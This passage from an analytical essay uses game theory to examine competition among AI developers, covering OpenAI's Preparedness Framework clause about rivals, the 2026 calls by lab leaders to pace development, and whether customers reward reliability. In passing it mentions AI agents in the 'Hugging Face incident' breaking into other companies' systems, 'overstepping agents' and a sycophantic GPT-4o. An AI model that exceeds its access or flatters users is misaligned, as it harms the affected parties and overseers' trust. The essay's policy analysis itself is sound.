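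Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked at more ordinary competition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that responsible development can be a collective action problem, in which each company would accept the cost of caution if it could count on the others to do the same. They name five things that make cooperation more likely:

- the companies trust one another;
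- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that breaks ranks gains little;
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The game with h = 4 meets only some of these conditions. A firm gains only 1 by releasing while its rival waits, and mutual release lowers each firm's payoff by 4. But exposure is large, because a firm's payoff falls from 5 to 0 if it waits while its rival releases. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield would therefore expect assurances about the rival's behaviour to help more than appeals to conscience.

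Firms that compete repeatedly can also punish each other for releasing early. Suppose that both wait until one releases early, after which both release early in every later round. The first to release early earns 6 in that round and 1 in each later round, compared with 5 per round if both keep waiting. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance of another round is at least 20%, or at least 45% if the rival takes one extra round to notice the early release. Cooperation is therefore harder when a firm can cut its testing without anyone seeing.

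### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause applies to the dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It doesn't give OpenAI permission to release a model that hallucinates more because a rival's does, but nothing in the framework forbids that.

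In the framework itself, OpenAI says that it must first rigorously confirm that a rival has made such a release. It can then lower the safeguards it requires for that capability only if three conditions hold:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

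OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can already get dangerous help elsewhere, a strict refusal by ChatGPT prevents less harm but still inconveniences honest researchers. The clause also has the merit of publicly committing OpenAI to announce any relaxation of its standards, which a company without such a clause could do quietly.

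In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that experts were divided over the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories. The clause drew sharper criticism. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said it signalled a coming race to the bottom and that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

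The third condition partly answers Marcus, since it stops OpenAI from dropping to its rival's level. But it still ties the minimum to the least careful developer, so OpenAI would only need to stay slightly above that developer.

The word "meaningfully" is the weaker point. Suppose a rival's model creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.3 with lighter ones. Choosing the lighter safeguards would raise the total from 5.1% to 5.3%. OpenAI might call that increase insignificant, although its own contribution would have tripled. If other developers then reason the same way, each starts from a slightly higher baseline than the last.

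Under a less noticed passage, rivals can affect decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This need not weaken the standard, but it makes competitors' behaviour a normal part of the review.

The clause still appears to be in force, though perhaps not for long. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, which linked to the April 2025 announcement. No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment made under the clause, so its use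 should be visible, but no public use has come to light.

### The calls for a slower pace

In 2026 the leaders of the largest developers began to argue publicly against the race they were in. OpenAI acted first, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these events had added urgency to its work on safeguards. According to TechSpot, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet.

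No competitor had agreed to stop at the same time, so this is an exception to the simple game, though the game does predict it if h has risen sharply. OpenAI's own models had just broken into other companies' systems, and TechSpot notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate about a week before the announcement.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that more capable agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards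 and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these steps.

Altman agreed with Anthropic's CEO the same day. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) quotes his promise to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

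Amodei's plan fits the theory of cooperation quite well. The evaluators would make it easier to see whether a rival is cutting corners, and common limits would keep a careful company from losing its market because it alone waited. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers take more time and keep their commercial advantage, which is the same bargain each firm in a prisoner's dilemma can get if the other keeps its word.

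Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, found it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they were unsure of their competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable in one respect, because a limit on progress favours whoever is ahead when it begins. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* asked whether antitrust enforcers would let competitors agree on a pace, and how investors would react to a slowdown when OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to go public.

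Governments at first showed little support for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. But in November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

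Releases did not noticeably stop. OpenAI's safety page lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 7 October, a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. A company can release many small models while slowing its most advanced research, so the list does not prove that the pledges were empty. The clearest sign of restraint is still the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI attributed to the model's behaviour and not to any agreement with rivals.

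The proposals also target loss of control and large cyberattacks. More time before launch could help testers find ordinary hallucinations and overstepping agents, but only if the company spends some of that time looking for them.

### Whether reliability wins customers

Competition can also reward caution if enough customers refuse to buy an unreliable product. In the game, suppose customers worth r hold out for the firm that waits. With h = 4, a firm that releases alone gets 6 − r instead of 6, and one that waits alone gets r instead of 0. Once r exceeds 1, or a tenth of the market, waiting is the better choice whether or not the rival releases. A fairly small group of careful buyers could therefore change the behaviour of both firms.

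Developers say that some customers care about trust and responsible practice. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that technical leadership will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company forces others to match it. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

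These claims come from interested parties and include no figures. The recruiting mechanism is believable, because there are only a few hundred such researchers and they are well informed. Amodei also admits that a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it leads the field, and that staying ahead speeds up everyone else.

Companies advertise reliability. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate on a legal test that fails any work with a material hallucination, and Google can point to the low hallucination rates of its Gemini 4 models. Such advertising shows that sellers expect buyers to care about reliability, but not that buyers have switched models because of it.

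Market share provides little evidence that customers reward reliability, and some of that evidence suggests the opposite. Gemini's progress alarmed OpenAI in December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That model had a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5, but it also answered more questions correctly, and customers may have noticed this or simply liked its other abilities. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, but the company also sells coding tools and agents, and we cannot credit its growth to reliability without knowing why customers chose it.

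Consumers struggle to reward accuracy because false answers look like true ones. Most people given a wrong birthday, for example, will never know. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and ChatGPT grew at record speed while inventing facts. Businesses have more reason to check, and a law firm that finds an invented precedent can cancel its contract. PYMNTS found that many businesses were still keeping generative models away from their customers in early 2025, so unreliability was costing developers sales that market-share comparisons would not show.
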